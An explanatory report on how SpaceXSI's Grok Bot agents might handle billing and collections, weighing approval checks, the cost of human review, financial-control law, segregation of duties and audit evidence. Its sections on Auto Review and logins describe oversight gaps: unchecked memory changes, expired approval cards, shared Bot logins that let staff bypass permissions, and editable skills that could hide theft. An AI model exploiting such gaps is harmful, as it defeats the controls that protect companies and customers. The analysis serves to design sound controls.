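### A new contract, step by step

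The following description of how Provisioning Bot might open Alder's account is reconstructed from the documentation. SpaceXSI's actual setup may differ, and the Slack channel, skill and messages are invented.

Alder signs its contract in December, and a salesperson posts a link to it in a Slack channel for new deals with the words "contract signed". The post starts a routine that Provisioning Bot's supervisor created in a private chat with the Bot. The routine starts whenever a message in that channel contains both a contract link and those words. A message that only asks whether Alder has signed doesn't start it, because it has no link.

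The Bot opens the contract through a connected app if the company's document store has one, and otherwise through the browser. If the file is unreadable because it is too large, encrypted or damaged, the Bot should stop and report the problem, because the easiest substitute to find might be the old quote with the $5,000 setup fee.

Next the Bot uses its skill for opening accounts to run the usual checks. It finds 200 seats for the year and no earlier account for Alder. If the order form showed 200 seats on one page and 250 on another, the skill should include an instruction to ask a person.

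The Bot then creates Alder's account in the subscription system and enters the quantity and the dates. Depending on the team's settings, it may first have to wait for a person's approval. Afterwards it opens the new record and compares it with the contract. This check would catch a typing error or an unsaved change, but probably not a misreading of the contract.

When the Bot finishes, it reports in the supervisor's chat, with links to the contract and the new account. Cursor recommends that a report on important work separate the facts the Bot found from its assumptions, and completed work from work awaiting approval. With the links and the quantity, a supervisor could check the work in a minute or two. If the report said only "Alder's account is ready", the supervisor would have to repeat the work to check it.

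Finally, Provisioning Bot sends a message to Billing Bot. Grok Bots can send each other messages that start work without a person in between, and the receiving Bot can reply later. Cursor advises giving each stage a single owner because two Bots working on the same stage may do it twice, which in billing could mean two invoices for one sale.

The message could contain only "bill Alder for 200 seats", or it could also include a link to the contract. Including the link is safer because Billing Bot is a useful second check only if it reads the contract itself.

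Cursor also requires a Bot that hands over work to act for one particular person. Here that would be the supervisor, who created the routine. The work would probably also run on the supervisor's computer and use their connected accounts, even though nobody had touched the keyboard since the salesperson posted the link.

### What a Bot remembers

A Bot's memory holds preferences, important facts, summaries of its work and a dated log of what it has done with each user. It saves these without asking and doesn't always mention it, according to SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots*. Users of a personal Bot have no screen for viewing its memory, so they have to ask the Bot what it remembers. They can also tell it to correct or forget something. For a Team Bot, the owner or a Manager also approves what it learns from colleagues on the team's behalf.

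Memory suits things that change slowly, such as the layout the Billing Lead prefers for a weekly report, but not account balances, prices or due dates. If Collections Bot remembers that Alder owes $1,000 and Alder pays that afternoon, the memory is wrong by the evening. SpaceXSI tells users to keep changing facts in the source system, which here is the ledger, and to have the Bot check it again before an important decision.

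If a colleague tells Collections Bot in a private chat that Alder has promised to pay by 20 February, the Bot may not have that information when it works with somebody else, who could then send Alder an unnecessary reminder. The promise belongs in the customer record, where everyone with access can find it.

SpaceXSI also warns against relying on memory alone for safety limits. Yet its example of a lasting rule for a Bot to remember is "never send external messages without approval", which is such a limit. An AI model considers a remembered rule alongside its other instructions, and it may overlook the rule or misjudge whether it applies. An approval setting works outside the Bot's memory and can stop the message even if the Bot has ignored the rule, so it is sensible to use both.

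### Which AI models do the work?

When Grok Bot went on sale in August, Constellation Research found no sign that the company had disclosed which models it used. The name suggests Grok, SpaceXSI's own family of models. *Grok Bot* (Rakt, 2026) reports that Musk announced in mid-October that the product would be able to use whichever model suited a task best, not only Grok. One example was Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, a rival AI company.

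By 12 November, SpaceXSI had confirmed that Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, either its own or one from an outside company on its list of approved data processors. The choice can change from one request to the next. Users cannot select or exclude a model, and the product doesn't show them which one it used. SpaceXSI names Opus 5.5 when it explains what users pay, so that model is evidently one of the options. SpaceXSI has not disclosed which model would read Alder's contract.

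Billing Bot would be a better check on Provisioning Bot if the two used different models, but an ordinary customer cannot arrange this or find out afterwards whether it happened. SpaceXSI's accountants may be better placed, since they work for the company that runs the system.

Changing models also makes past results a weaker guide to future ones. A billing skill that worked on 50 contracts in November could run on another model in December, and the new model might handle an unusual discount differently. The accountants could regularly test the skill on a few old contracts with known answers, in a setting where it can't send real invoices, to have some chance of noticing a change before their customers do.

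Copes advises against using Grok Bot where control over the model is essential, and recommends ordinary code for deterministic jobs, where the same input should always give the same output. Much of billing is deterministic. Once the quantity, price and term are known, a one-line formula gives the same total every time, whichever model read the contract. A careful setup would have the AI find these values in the contract and the billing software calculate the total.

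## When must a person decide?

A person may have to decide what to do about a contract even when a Bot has read it correctly. Bains and colleagues write that the accounting Bots involve people for "human judgment or approval", which are different things.

A decision needs judgment when the company's rules do not settle the case. It needs approval when a person has to authorise the action, even if the right answer is obvious. Suppose Billing Bot sends Alder's $6,000 setup invoice twice, under two numbers. Cancelling the duplicate takes no judgment, because Alder bought the service only once, but the company may still want someone to authorise a $6,000 credit note. If Alder asks whether its contractors can attend the training sessions, and the order form mentions only "staff", answering takes judgment because someone has to interpret that word, though few companies require formal approval for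 an email reply.

A company can write down in advance which actions need approval, and software can stop the Bot at each one. Because the company cannot list every case that will need judgment, it depends partly on the Bot to notice when its instructions no longer fit the situation.

### Where rules fall short

Seven decisions between contract and payment commonly go to a person. The examples here are invented, and SpaceXSI may draw its own lines elsewhere.

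A rule can detect unusual contract terms by comparing a contract with the standard version, but a person has to decide what they mean. For example, if Alder may cancel when the service is "materially unsuitable", someone has to decide what would count. At SpaceXSI the Deal Desk does this, and Wang and colleagues want its staff to concentrate on the decisions that need their judgment. The accountants need the Deal Desk's answer in writing, or Provisioning Bot and Billing Bot may interpret the clause differently.

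Disputed invoices are fairly easy to settle when the contract contains the answer, as it did for Alder's second training session, but harder when the two sides disagree about what happened. Suppose Alder refuses to pay for a week in which 40 of its employees couldn't sign in. The fault could lie with SpaceXSI or with Alder's own sign-in system, and the contract may not cover the case. That access is worth about $370, so a manager might reasonably waive that amount to keep a customer that pays $96,000 a year, even if SpaceXSI was probably not at fault.

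Credit notes that correct a clear mistake usually need a person's approval. A credit note reduces what a customer owes without any money arriving, so a dishonest employee could use a false one to hide a stolen payment. A company might let the Bot issue credit notes of up to $500 without approval, but that limit would not stop it from issuing ten of $450 to the same customer. The company would also need a limit on the total.

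Unmatched payments are less urgent. If $7,300 arrives from "AF Holdings", it could belong to Alder Freight, Alder Foods or a stranger who typed the wrong account number. The Bot can leave the money in the holding account for a few days with little harm while it asks the likely customers. Returning the money is riskier because in one common fraud, someone overpays, asks for a refund to a different account, and keeps the refund when the original payment fails. A rule that returned unidentified money on request would make this fraud easier.

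A customer may also ask for a payment plan. If Alder wanted to pay the $96,000 it owed in six monthly instalments of $16,000, a rule could check whether it had paid on time before, but that history wouldn't show whether it was briefly short of cash or close to bankruptcy. A plan would suit a brief shortage, but if Alder were close to bankruptcy, SpaceXSI might do better to press for payment now.

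A write-off removes a debt from the ledger because the company no longer expects to collect it. Unlike a credit note, it does not normally release the customer from the debt. Write-off rules often use the age of the invoice, which can be misleading. A government agency may pay reliably after 120 days, while an invoice to a bankrupt company may be worthless before it is due.

Cutting off a customer can do the most damage in the shortest time. The age of the debt is again a poor guide, because a customer whose payment is unmatched in the holding account looks like one that has ignored ten reminders. Provisioning Bot could reopen the account quickly, but 200 employees might already have lost a morning's work.

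In all seven cases, a rule can still send the decision to a person. For instance, a rule could block the suspension of any account marked "open dispute" until somebody has looked at it, and applying the rule doesn't require deciding who is right.

### How Grok Bot asks for approval

Grok Bot has a check called Auto Review, which is on by default. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security* describes it as a separate AI model that evaluates risky actions before a Bot takes them. Auto Review can allow an action, require approval or deny it. According to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, most actions run without the Bot asking for consent. When an action needs consent, the Bot shows a card in the chat with the proposed operation and its details, and waits.

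The user can allow the action once, always allow similar actions, or deny it. After a denial, the Bot does not try the action or ask about it again until the user sends another message. Choosing "Always allow" saves a rule, so choosing it for one harmless credit note could loosen the checks on later ones.

Users can also write their own rules in plain words, up to 20 that make the Bot ask first and 20 that let it proceed. An accountant might write "Ask first before issuing a credit note" and "Allow automatically when matching a payment whose amount and invoice number both agree". The first rule always stops a matching action, while the second lets the Bot proceed only if Auto Review finds no other reason to stop. If two rules conflict, the Bot asks. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can prevent staff from switching off Auto Review and can add rules for the whole team. Employees' rules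 can then only make the checks stricter.

Auto Review uses only the user's own messages, not text in emails or on web pages, to determine what the user has asked for. This is a sensible precaution for a billing department, where customers write every day to ask for money back. If Alder writes "please credit us $1,000", Auto Review should not treat that as an instruction from an accountant.

Auto Review is an AI model, so it can misjudge an action or overlook a rule. SpaceXSI says it also skips some actions, including changes to a Bot's memory and most changes to settings. A Bot could therefore save a wrong payment deadline unchecked, although Auto Review should still check the reminder the Bot later tries to send. In addition to Auto Review, SpaceXSI recommends giving Bots only the access they need. If Collections Bot's login can't issue credit notes, the accounting software will block any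 attempt to create one, even if Auto Review allows it.

On a Team Bot, each employee answers the cards for their own requests. If a junior accountant asks Collections Bot for a $6,000 credit note, the junior accountant gets the card, not the Collections and Support Lead. The click confirms that the junior accountant wants the credit note. A company that also wants the lead's permission needs another step, such as an approval stage in its accounting software.

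An approval card that comes from a chat message waits until somebody answers, but one from a routine or other background work expires after 30 minutes. SpaceXSI sends Alder's invoices on 1 January, when most accountants are at home. If a routine started that morning and Auto Review asked for approval, the card could expire before anyone saw it, and the invoices would not go out until a person told the Bot to try again. When nobody answers, it is usually safest for the Bot to do nothing, but a team that keeps finding expired cards will be tempted to press "Always allow".

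When a Bot writes an email from its own address as part of a routine, the email stays a draft until a person presses Send. If Collections Bot sent its scheduled reminders this way, someone would have to press Send for each one. An email with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read always waits for approval, which could delay an invoice sent as an unusual file.

### What SpaceXSI advises customers to hold back

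SpaceXSI tells customers to start with tasks in which the Bot only reads information or prepares drafts. It recommends requiring approval before the Bot sends, publishes, buys or deletes anything, or changes live systems. It also advises setting clear limits on financial transfers, permission changes and the acceptance of legal terms.

Applied strictly, this advice would have a person decide near the end of most of the five accounting jobs. Billing Bot sends invoices, Billing Support Bot sends answers and Collections Bot sends reminders. When Provisioning Bot opens or closes an account, it changes a live system and somebody's permissions. The case for working without a person is strongest for Cash Applications Bot, because matching a payment changes only the company's own records and a clerk can normally undo the match.

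The finance examples in SpaceXSI's *Use Cases* are equally cautious. In one, a Bot matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders, lists those that don't match and drafts a note about each, with the instruction "don't approve or pay anything". In another, three Bots prepare the month-end close, the work of completing a month's accounts. Two match invoices and expenses, and the third lists every mismatch for a person to sign off.

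These suggestions are for new users, and a more experienced team could reasonably go further. Even so, they differ from the arrangement described in the accounting announcement, in which each Bot owns a job "end to end". Either SpaceXSI's accountants still approve many of the final steps, or they have given their Bots more freedom than the company recommends to beginners.

Cursor's principle for moving between the two is that "routines earn trust the same way people do". It advises automating the preparation of work before automating its execution, and testing a routine again after a website, app or file format changes. In a test, the user should check whether the Bot used current information, kept links to its sources and stopped where it should. An earlier guide from SpaceXSI says a routine also needs a rule for retrying, which matters in billing because a Bot that retries after an error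 might send the same invoice twice.

### How the support team gave its Bot more freedom

SpaceXSI's customer support team says it took a gradual approach, which it calls "crawl, walk, run". It first connected the Bot to a few systems, including Plain, which stores customers' support requests, and Linear, which tracks faults. The Bot then worked as though responsible for each request, but it could still only write internal notes and make approved changes.

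This let the staff check whether the Bot had understood a problem and proposed the right next step before a mistake could reach a customer. As the results became more reliable, SpaceXSI added traces and evaluations to every run. A trace records the steps the Bot took, and an evaluation tests the result. If a Bot gave a customer the wrong answer, a trace might show that it had opened the wrong document.

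The accounting team could run a similar trial with payments. For a few weeks, Cash Applications Bot would propose which invoices each payment covered while an accountant made the entries independently. The team could then count the disagreements and sort them by cause. If the Bot matched 400 simple payments correctly but got 6 of 20 partial payments wrong, the team could let it handle the simple payments and keep approving its matches for partial ones.

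Bains and colleagues describe no such stages when they introduce the five Bots. They write that each Bot has a "carefully scoped responsibility", so somebody has limited its job, but they don't say how the team tested the Bots or when it loosened the controls. The team has only started to assign the jobs, so it may well be moving gradually too.

Two employees quoted at Grok Bot's launch supervised their Bots less closely. Emma, who works in operations, told SpaceXAI that she used to check on her Bots every 15 minutes and now lets them work. Bennett, the salesperson who no longer checks a Bot's work, claimed to be two to three times more efficient as a result. Some of that gain comes from skipping the review. To know whether skipping it was worthwhile, Bennett would have to count the Bot's mistakes, which is difficult without checking its work.

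### When is a review worth its cost?

Bennett may still be right to skip the review if mistakes are rare and cheap. A review pays for itself when

error probability × loss × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review.

This example assumes that a Bot gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong, a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, and each review costs $10. Reviewing an action then saves, on average, 0.8 per cent of the possible loss (0.01 × 0.8). The review costs more than it saves if the possible loss is below $1,250 ($10 ÷ 0.008).

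Under this rule, the Bot could handle Alder's $1,000 shortfall alone. If it made a mistake and SpaceXSI never collected the money, the company would lose the full amount, so a review would save $8 on average but cost $10. The $6,000 credit note for the duplicate invoice should go to a person, because SpaceXSI could lose $6,000 if the second invoice were not a duplicate, and a review would save $48 on average.

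The loss in the formula is the damage a wrong action could do, which can be much larger than the amount on the invoice. If Collections Bot proposed suspending Alder over the missing $1,000, a wrongful suspension could cost SpaceXSI next year's $96,000 subscription. Reviewing the proposal would save $768 on average, even though the unpaid balance is below the threshold.

The threshold is also sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows for a $10 review.

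| Bot's error rate | Threshold if the reviewer catches 80% | Threshold if the reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $500 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $25,000 |

The formula leaves out some costs of review. A reviewer may reject a correct action, and if an invoice waits two days for approval, the customer may pay two days later. The formula also applies only where the company is free to choose, since some financial controls are compulsory whatever they cost.

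### Unknown and repeated errors

A company starting to use a Bot does not know the Bot's error rate, and a short run of good results is weaker evidence than it seems. If an accountant checks 50 invoices perfectly and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 invoices with no errors found, or about 375 if the accountant catches only 80 per cent of errors.

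Those invoices also have to resemble the ones the Bot will handle later. Three hundred standard invoices are little help in estimating how often the Bot will make mistakes on a contract with two free months and a right to cancel. It therefore makes sense to review almost everything at first, even amounts too small for the formula to justify a review, because each early check also helps estimate the error rate.

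The formula treats each action separately, but a Bot may make the same mistake many times. Suppose a new discount clause appears in 300 contracts, and Billing Bot has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it. Each misread contract costs $200. If the errors were independent, the Bot would misread three contracts on average. Checking all 300 would cost $3,000 and save only $480.

If the Bot instead reads the clause the same way every time, it gets either all 300 contracts right or all 300 wrong. The average loss without review is still $600, but one $10 check of the first contract has an 80 per cent chance of exposing a $60,000 mistake if there is one, so it saves the same $480 on average. A team should therefore check the first few uses of any new clause, price or skill, even when each invoice is small, and correct the others if it finds an error.

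### How well do people catch mistakes?

The 80 per cent in these calculations is probably generous for someone who approves similar requests all day. People tend to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Research on tasks such as baggage screening has also found that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Checking invoices is a different task, but it could produce the same problem. An accountant who approves 50 invoices a day from a Bot with a 1 per cent error rate will meet a mistake about once every two working days. Pressing "Allow" will be right nearly every time, so it may become a habit.

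A better Bot could therefore make its reviewers less careful. Suppose its error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, but reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the errors instead of 80. Undetected errors fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 actions, so the company is still better off, but a manager who still counts on reviewers to find most mistakes will be wrong.

The value of a review also depends on how long the reviewer spends on it. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, $10 buys ten minutes, enough to open a contract and compare it with an invoice. A 30-second look costs only 50 cents but might catch 10 per cent of errors. For the $6,000 credit note, the quick look would save $6 on average, compared with $48 for the full review. Bowie and Hopkinson's support engineer approved a batch of 204 tickets in September. Ten minutes on each would have taken 34 hours, so the engineer presumably spent less time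 than that.

The information a reviewer can see may matter more than how long they spend reviewing it. A card that proposes a $6,000 credit note for Alder can be clear and still be wrong. The reviewer needs both invoices and the order form to find out whether the second invoice is a duplicate. Cursor recommends source links, which would let the reviewer check these documents, and advises having the Bot list anything it couldn't verify.

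A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to a set of test invoices. If the team plants 50 wrong prices and the reviewers find 35, they catch 70 per cent of that kind of error. The test will probably overstate the share they catch in ordinary work, because people who know about the test look harder, and a set with many planted errors gives them more practice at finding them.

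### When the Bot does not ask

Reviewers can also catch errors only in the work that reaches them. SpaceXSI wrote in November that Bots can "bring people in when a decision requires their judgment", but a Bot first has to recognise such a decision. If it misses a cancellation clause, for example, the case may look simple, and the Bot will have no reason to ask a person about the clause.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 contracts need judgment, and Billing Bot flags 40 of them but processes the other 10 as routine. The Billing Lead receives 40 sensible questions and may conclude that the Bot reliably asks for help when it should. If the lead checks a random 5 per cent of the 960 unflagged contracts, there is only about a 40 per cent chance that the sample of 48 will include any of the 10 that the Bot missed.

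Random checks are still worth doing because they can find unexpected kinds of mistakes, but for known risks it is better not to depend on the Bot to ask. The company could send a person every contract that the Deal Desk has marked as non-standard, every proposed suspension, and every credit note above a set amount. Ordinary accounting software can apply rules like these using fields in its records. Such a rule would work even if the Bot had misread the contract, as long as the Deal Desk had marked it correctly.

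## Can the Bots meet the rules for financial controls?

SpaceX's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so US law on internal controls applies to the whole company, including SpaceXSI. An internal control is a rule or check meant to keep accounts correct and money safe, such as having a second person approve every credit note. SpaceX therefore has to consider the law as well as cost when choosing its controls.

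US securities law requires a listed company to have controls that give reasonable assurance that its accounts are right, whether people or AI agents do the accounting. It does not forbid the use of AI agents. SpaceXSI's five Bots could work within such controls, but whether they do depends mainly on who can log in to which systems, who can change each Bot's instructions, and what records remain.

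### What the law requires, and from when

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 302 makes a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

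Each year, under Section 404(a), management must assess whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at year-end and publish its conclusion. Under Section 404(b), the outside auditor must also give its own opinion on the controls.

Some companies are exempt from 404(b), including "emerging growth companies", which are newly listed companies with fairly low revenue. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document from May, shows that SpaceX is not an emerging growth company. SpaceX did register as a "non-accelerated filer", which is also an exempt category, but a company of its size normally loses that status after about a year of public reporting.

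A newly listed company gets time to prepare for section 404. The table also includes an older duty, from a 1977 law, to keep accurate records and adequate accounting controls.

| Duty | Who must do it | When it applies to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accurate records and adequate controls | The company | Since the listing in June 2026 |
| Certify reports (section 302) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Since the first quarterly report, for April to June 2026 |
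| Assess the controls (section 404(a)) | Management | Annual report for 2027, due in early 2028 |
| Give an independent opinion on the controls (section 404(b)) | Outside auditor | Annual report for 2027, due in early 2028 |

Until the first section 404 assessment, the officers may also omit some statements about financial reporting controls from their certificates. So when SpaceXSI announced its accounting Bots in November 2026, the law did not yet require anyone to have tested the controls around them to the section 404 standard. The first assessment will cover the controls as they stand on 31 December 2027, about thirteen months after the announcement. SpaceXSI has less time than that to get controls running, because each one has to run for a while before anyone can test whether it works.

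### What SpaceX has said about its controls

Eleven days before the listing, SpaceX told investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) that its controls "currently do not meet all of the standards" of section 404. The company had no comprehensive documentation of its controls, had not yet tested them as the section requires, and had already found deficiencies.

SpaceX did not report a material weakness in that document but said it could not rule one out. A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in financial controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the published accounts will go undetected. Newly listed companies often give such warnings, partly because their lawyers would rather disclose too much than too little.

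The passage about the AI division is more specific. After buying xAI in February, SpaceX had to give it a management team, an organisational structure, and controls suited to a larger company. "Many of these steps are not yet complete," SpaceX wrote. Less than six months later, the division announced it was starting to give accounting jobs to Bots.

This timing could help, because a team that is still writing its procedures can design them around the Bots, which is easier than refitting old ones. But the team also has to document a process while changing who carries it out, and a test of the old arrangement may be of little use in judging the new one.

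SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for July to September, has at most a page on controls and procedures. There, a company states whether its officers consider its disclosure controls effective and reports changes that materially affected its financial controls. The announcement about the five Bots came in the following quarter, which the annual report due in early 2027 will cover. That report is the next place to look for signs that SpaceX regards the Bots as a material change.

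A misread clause may be too small an error to matter to auditors, because SpaceX is so large. Fortune put its second-quarter revenue at $7.8 billion. When a company is making losses, auditors often start from about 0.5 per cent of annual revenue when deciding which errors matter. At the second-quarter rate, that would be about $156 million a year. A misread clause that cost $600,000 a month would add up to $7.2 million a year, less than a twentieth of that amount.

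However, the test for a material weakness covers errors that a flaw could let through as well as those that have already happened. If the same Bot also used the same instructions to bill SpaceXSI's largest customers, a small error on 300 ordinary contracts could be evidence of a much larger risk.

In May, before SpaceX's listing, SOC Investment Group asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, to review SpaceX's financial disclosures for accuracy. The group advises union-affiliated pension funds. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* noted that it owned no SpaceX shares. Its request isn't evidence of an error, and it came months before the accounting announcement.

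### How separate jobs prevent a theft

Segregation of duties, one of the oldest financial controls, splits a transaction's steps so that no one person can both commit and hide a fraud. For example, it would prevent a dishonest clerk at SpaceXSI from both recording payments and cancelling debts.

Alder pays its $6,000 setup invoice in full. The clerk's friend runs Birch Catering, another customer that owes $6,000. The clerk records Alder's money as a payment from Birch, which clears Birch's debt. Alder now appears to still owe $6,000, and the clerk cancels that debt with a credit note.

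Neither customer gets a reminder, so neither has a reason to complain. The bank statement matches the ledger because $6,000 did arrive. SpaceXSI has lost $6,000, and the main trace is a credit note that looks like an ordinary billing correction.

If the clerk can't cancel debts, Alder's invoice stays open. Somebody in collections sends a reminder, and Alder replies with proof of payment, which exposes the false entry. The control works because a clerk who wants to hide the theft has to ask a colleague to issue the credit note, and the colleague might refuse or report the request.

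### Do five Bots count as five people?

SpaceXSI's division of work looks much like segregation of duties. Each Bot has one main job, and a company could deny it the powers that would be dangerous to combine with that job. The limits in the last column are ordinary accounting practice, but SpaceXSI may have set different ones.

| Bot | Main job | What it should not also be able to do |
|---|---|---|
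| Provisioning Bot | Open and close accounts | Change prices or cancel invoices |
| Billing Bot | Produce invoices | Record payments |
| Billing Support Bot | Answer questions about bills | Issue credit notes |
| Cash Applications Bot | Match payments to invoices | Cancel debts or send refunds |
| Collections Bot | Pursue late payments | Record payments or cancel debts |

But dividing the work among five Bots may protect less against fraud than dividing it among five people. The dishonest clerk had to worry that a colleague would refuse, whereas one manager might be able to give two Bots the necessary instructions. Grok Bot's Auto Review would be little protection, since part of its task is to check whether an action is what the user asked for, and the manager would have asked for it.

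Who controls the Bots matters more than how many there are. For each employee, SpaceXSI would need to list everything that person can do directly, through any Bot they can use, or by editing a Bot's instructions. If one person's list includes both recording payments and cancelling debts, the separation of duties has failed, even if a different Bot does each job.

In the organisation chart, Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot both report to the Collections and Support Lead. If this lead can edit both Bots and approve credit notes, the lead could do everything the dishonest clerk did. The arrangement would be much safer if the Billing Lead, who supervises neither Bot, had to approve credit notes.

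#### Logins

Another difficulty is that a user's Bots share a computer, so an accountant who chats privately with Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot may be giving each Bot the other's logins. Cursor says connected apps are also "account-wide", so an app the accountant connects for one of their own Bots is available to all of them. A Team Bot owned by a colleague has to ask before using it.

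Giving each Bot its own login to the accounting software only partly meets the rules for financial controls, unless the company also keeps those logins under separate user accounts.

When the team uses the Bots in Slack channels, each Bot should have its own computer, which removes that problem but can create another. Suppose a junior accountant has no permission to issue credit notes but Billing Bot's shared login does. If the junior accountant asks the Bot for a credit note, the accounting software checks only the Bot's login and allows it, so the junior accountant gets around the company's restriction. An approval stage in the accounting software would prevent this if it applied to every login.

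#### Instructions

Editing rights need the same care. Wang and colleagues write that in SpaceXSI's sales department, the people who know each job best help to build and maintain its Team Bot. This is a good way to make a Bot accurate, but in accounting it could also let people rewrite the controls meant to check their own work. For example, someone who can edit Cash Applications Bot's skill could tell it to treat payments from Alder as payments from Birch.

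Companies have long had this problem with ordinary software. They usually let a programmer write a change to the accounting system but require somebody else to approve it before it goes live. SpaceXSI could treat changes to a Bot's skills and shared memories the same way. For example, the Billing Lead might propose a new rule for discounts, and an accountant outside the billing team might test and approve it.

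Finally, someone outside the chain should compare the bank statement with the ledger and review the month's credit notes. This can catch a theft even when the other separations have failed. A reviewer who phoned Alder about its $6,000 credit note would learn that Alder had paid the invoice.

An organisation chart doesn't show whether SpaceXSI does any of this. An outsider would also need to know whether the five Bots share a computer, who can edit them, which logins each can use, and who approves credit notes. The company may have good controls in all four areas.

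### What an auditor would ask to see

An auditor needs more than a manager's word as evidence that a control worked. Suppose Billing Bot proposed a $6,000 credit note in March because it had sent Alder's setup invoice twice. Nearly a year later, an auditor picks that credit note from a list and wants to know who or what issued it, on which evidence, under which version of the instructions, and who approved it.

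| Question | What Grok Bot can supply | What the company may have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | Audit records, in the enterprise version | A separate login for each Bot in the accounting software |
| On which evidence? | Links to sources, if the skill asks for them | Copies of the documents as they were in March |
| Under which instructions? | The current skill | Dated copies of earlier versions |
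| Who approved it? | An approval card in the chat | Proof that this person had the authority |

The first question is hard to answer when a Bot uses an accountant's login, because the accounting software will normally record the accountant's name and the entry will look the same as one made by hand. Grok Bot uses Cursor's single sign-on, as Constellation Research noted at the launch, and this helps connect each request with an employee. The auditor would still have to match Grok Bot's record of the request with the accounting software's record of the change, which is much easier if the Bot has its own login.

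Instructions are a problem because a Bot's behaviour depends on its memory and the AI model as well as its written skill, and both the memory and the model can change without anybody editing the skill. An auditor with an exact copy of March's skill might still be unable to reproduce March's result.

An auditor may need to test a program only once for each kind of case if the program always applies the same rule and the company controls changes to it. For a check that a person performs many times a day, auditors commonly test 25 or more examples. A Bot that reads contracts is more like the person, since it may handle two similar contracts differently. If the billing software does the arithmetic, the auditor can still test that part once.

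Some evidence is also easy to lose. Cursor warns that deleting a Bot removes its conversation and routines, and recommends hiding the Bot instead if its work may matter later. The approval cards appear in those conversations, so an employee who deleted an old Bot could delete proof of a year's approvals unless the company had kept it elsewhere. Because chats with a Team Bot are private, a supervisor who wants to review approvals would also need another way to see them.

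Cursor advises users not to rely on an emoji reaction alone for a safety-critical decision. The same caution makes sense for accounting approvals, because a thumbs-up under a proposed credit note could mean "approved" or only "seen".

The traces that SpaceXSI's customer support team keeps are close to what an auditor would want for a credit note. The accounting team could keep similar traces, but it would have to store them for long enough and stop anyone from altering them.

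### What the enterprise version adds

When Grok Bot first appeared, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* listed questions that large companies would need answered before using it for real work. The questions covered identity, stored credentials, audit trails, approval thresholds, record retention, and recovery from wrong actions.

The September enterprise version addresses several of these. SpaceXSI describes access controls that limit who can use the Bots and what the Bots can reach, network controls that limit which websites they can visit, and audit controls that record their actions. These are the right categories for accounting work. However, the September announcement doesn't list what each audit record contains, so it's unclear whether an auditor could trace Alder's credit note from the request to the ledger.

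Recovery depends mostly on the accounting software. Cursor says that telling a Bot to stop does not undo what it has already done. A company can reverse a wrong ledger entry with a second entry, but it can't take back an invoice that a customer has read. eWeek pointed out that an agent with access to many systems can spread a wrong decision to more of them.

Other companies that use Grok Bot for accounting face an extra step, because a company's auditor usually asks for a SOC 1 report from any outside supplier whose system affects the company's accounts. In this report, an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls. A general security certificate is a poor substitute because a system can be secure against hackers and still produce wrong invoices.

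### What the standard-setters say about AI

The three main US bodies in this field apply their existing rules to accounting work done by AI and add some advice. None of them has a separate, easier standard for it.

Most US companies assess their controls with a framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. The framework has five parts: the control environment (who is responsible for controls and how seriously they take them), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. For Billing Bot, these could mean naming a person responsible for it, listing the ways it might misread a contract, requiring approval for unusual invoices, passing on reliable contract data, and checking its results every month.

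In early 2026, COSO published guidance on generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content. The guidance applies the same framework to these systems, including those that process transactions or carry out several steps by themselves. It is voluntary, but an auditor may ask a company that relies on the COSO framework why it has ignored COSO's advice.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, so they will examine the records that provisioning and billing produce. A change for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025 also requires auditors who use electronic information that a company received from outside to evaluate whether it is reliable, for example by checking whether the company could have altered it. Alder's emailed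 remittance advice is this kind of information.

The PCAOB's staff also reported in 2024 on conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. Most uses in financial reporting were then at an early stage, with people closely supervising simple tasks. The report predates products like Grok Bot by two years, so it is now a poor guide to what companies do. Its main point for auditors, that using AI does not reduce a person's responsibility for the work, still holds.

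SEC rules define control over financial reporting as a process that the top officers design or supervise. The process has to ensure that records are accurate in reasonable detail, that money moves only with proper authorisation, and that the company prevents or promptly detects any unauthorised use of its assets that could materially affect the accounts. The SEC's 2007 guidance for managers lets them concentrate on the areas where a serious error is most likely, and has no special test for AI. To meet the definition, a company has to show both that its Bot is usually right and how it would find out when the Bot was wrong.

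### False invoices, changed bank details and hidden instructions

Most fraud against accounting departments relies on deceiving an honest employee. The two most common methods are a false invoice for something nobody ordered and a message that appears to come from a known supplier and gives new bank details.

In 2018 the SEC reported on nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total to emails of this sort. It brought no charges, but it warned that companies' accounting controls have to take such deception into account. Several had rules that might have stopped the payments, but employees misunderstood the rules or did not notice that the requests were suspicious.

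The five Bots collect money, so they are less exposed than Bots that pay suppliers. Refunds are the main exception. Criminals could also impersonate SpaceXSI and send Alder a false invoice with different bank details. Alder would lose the money first, but SpaceXSI would have an unpaid invoice and an angry customer.

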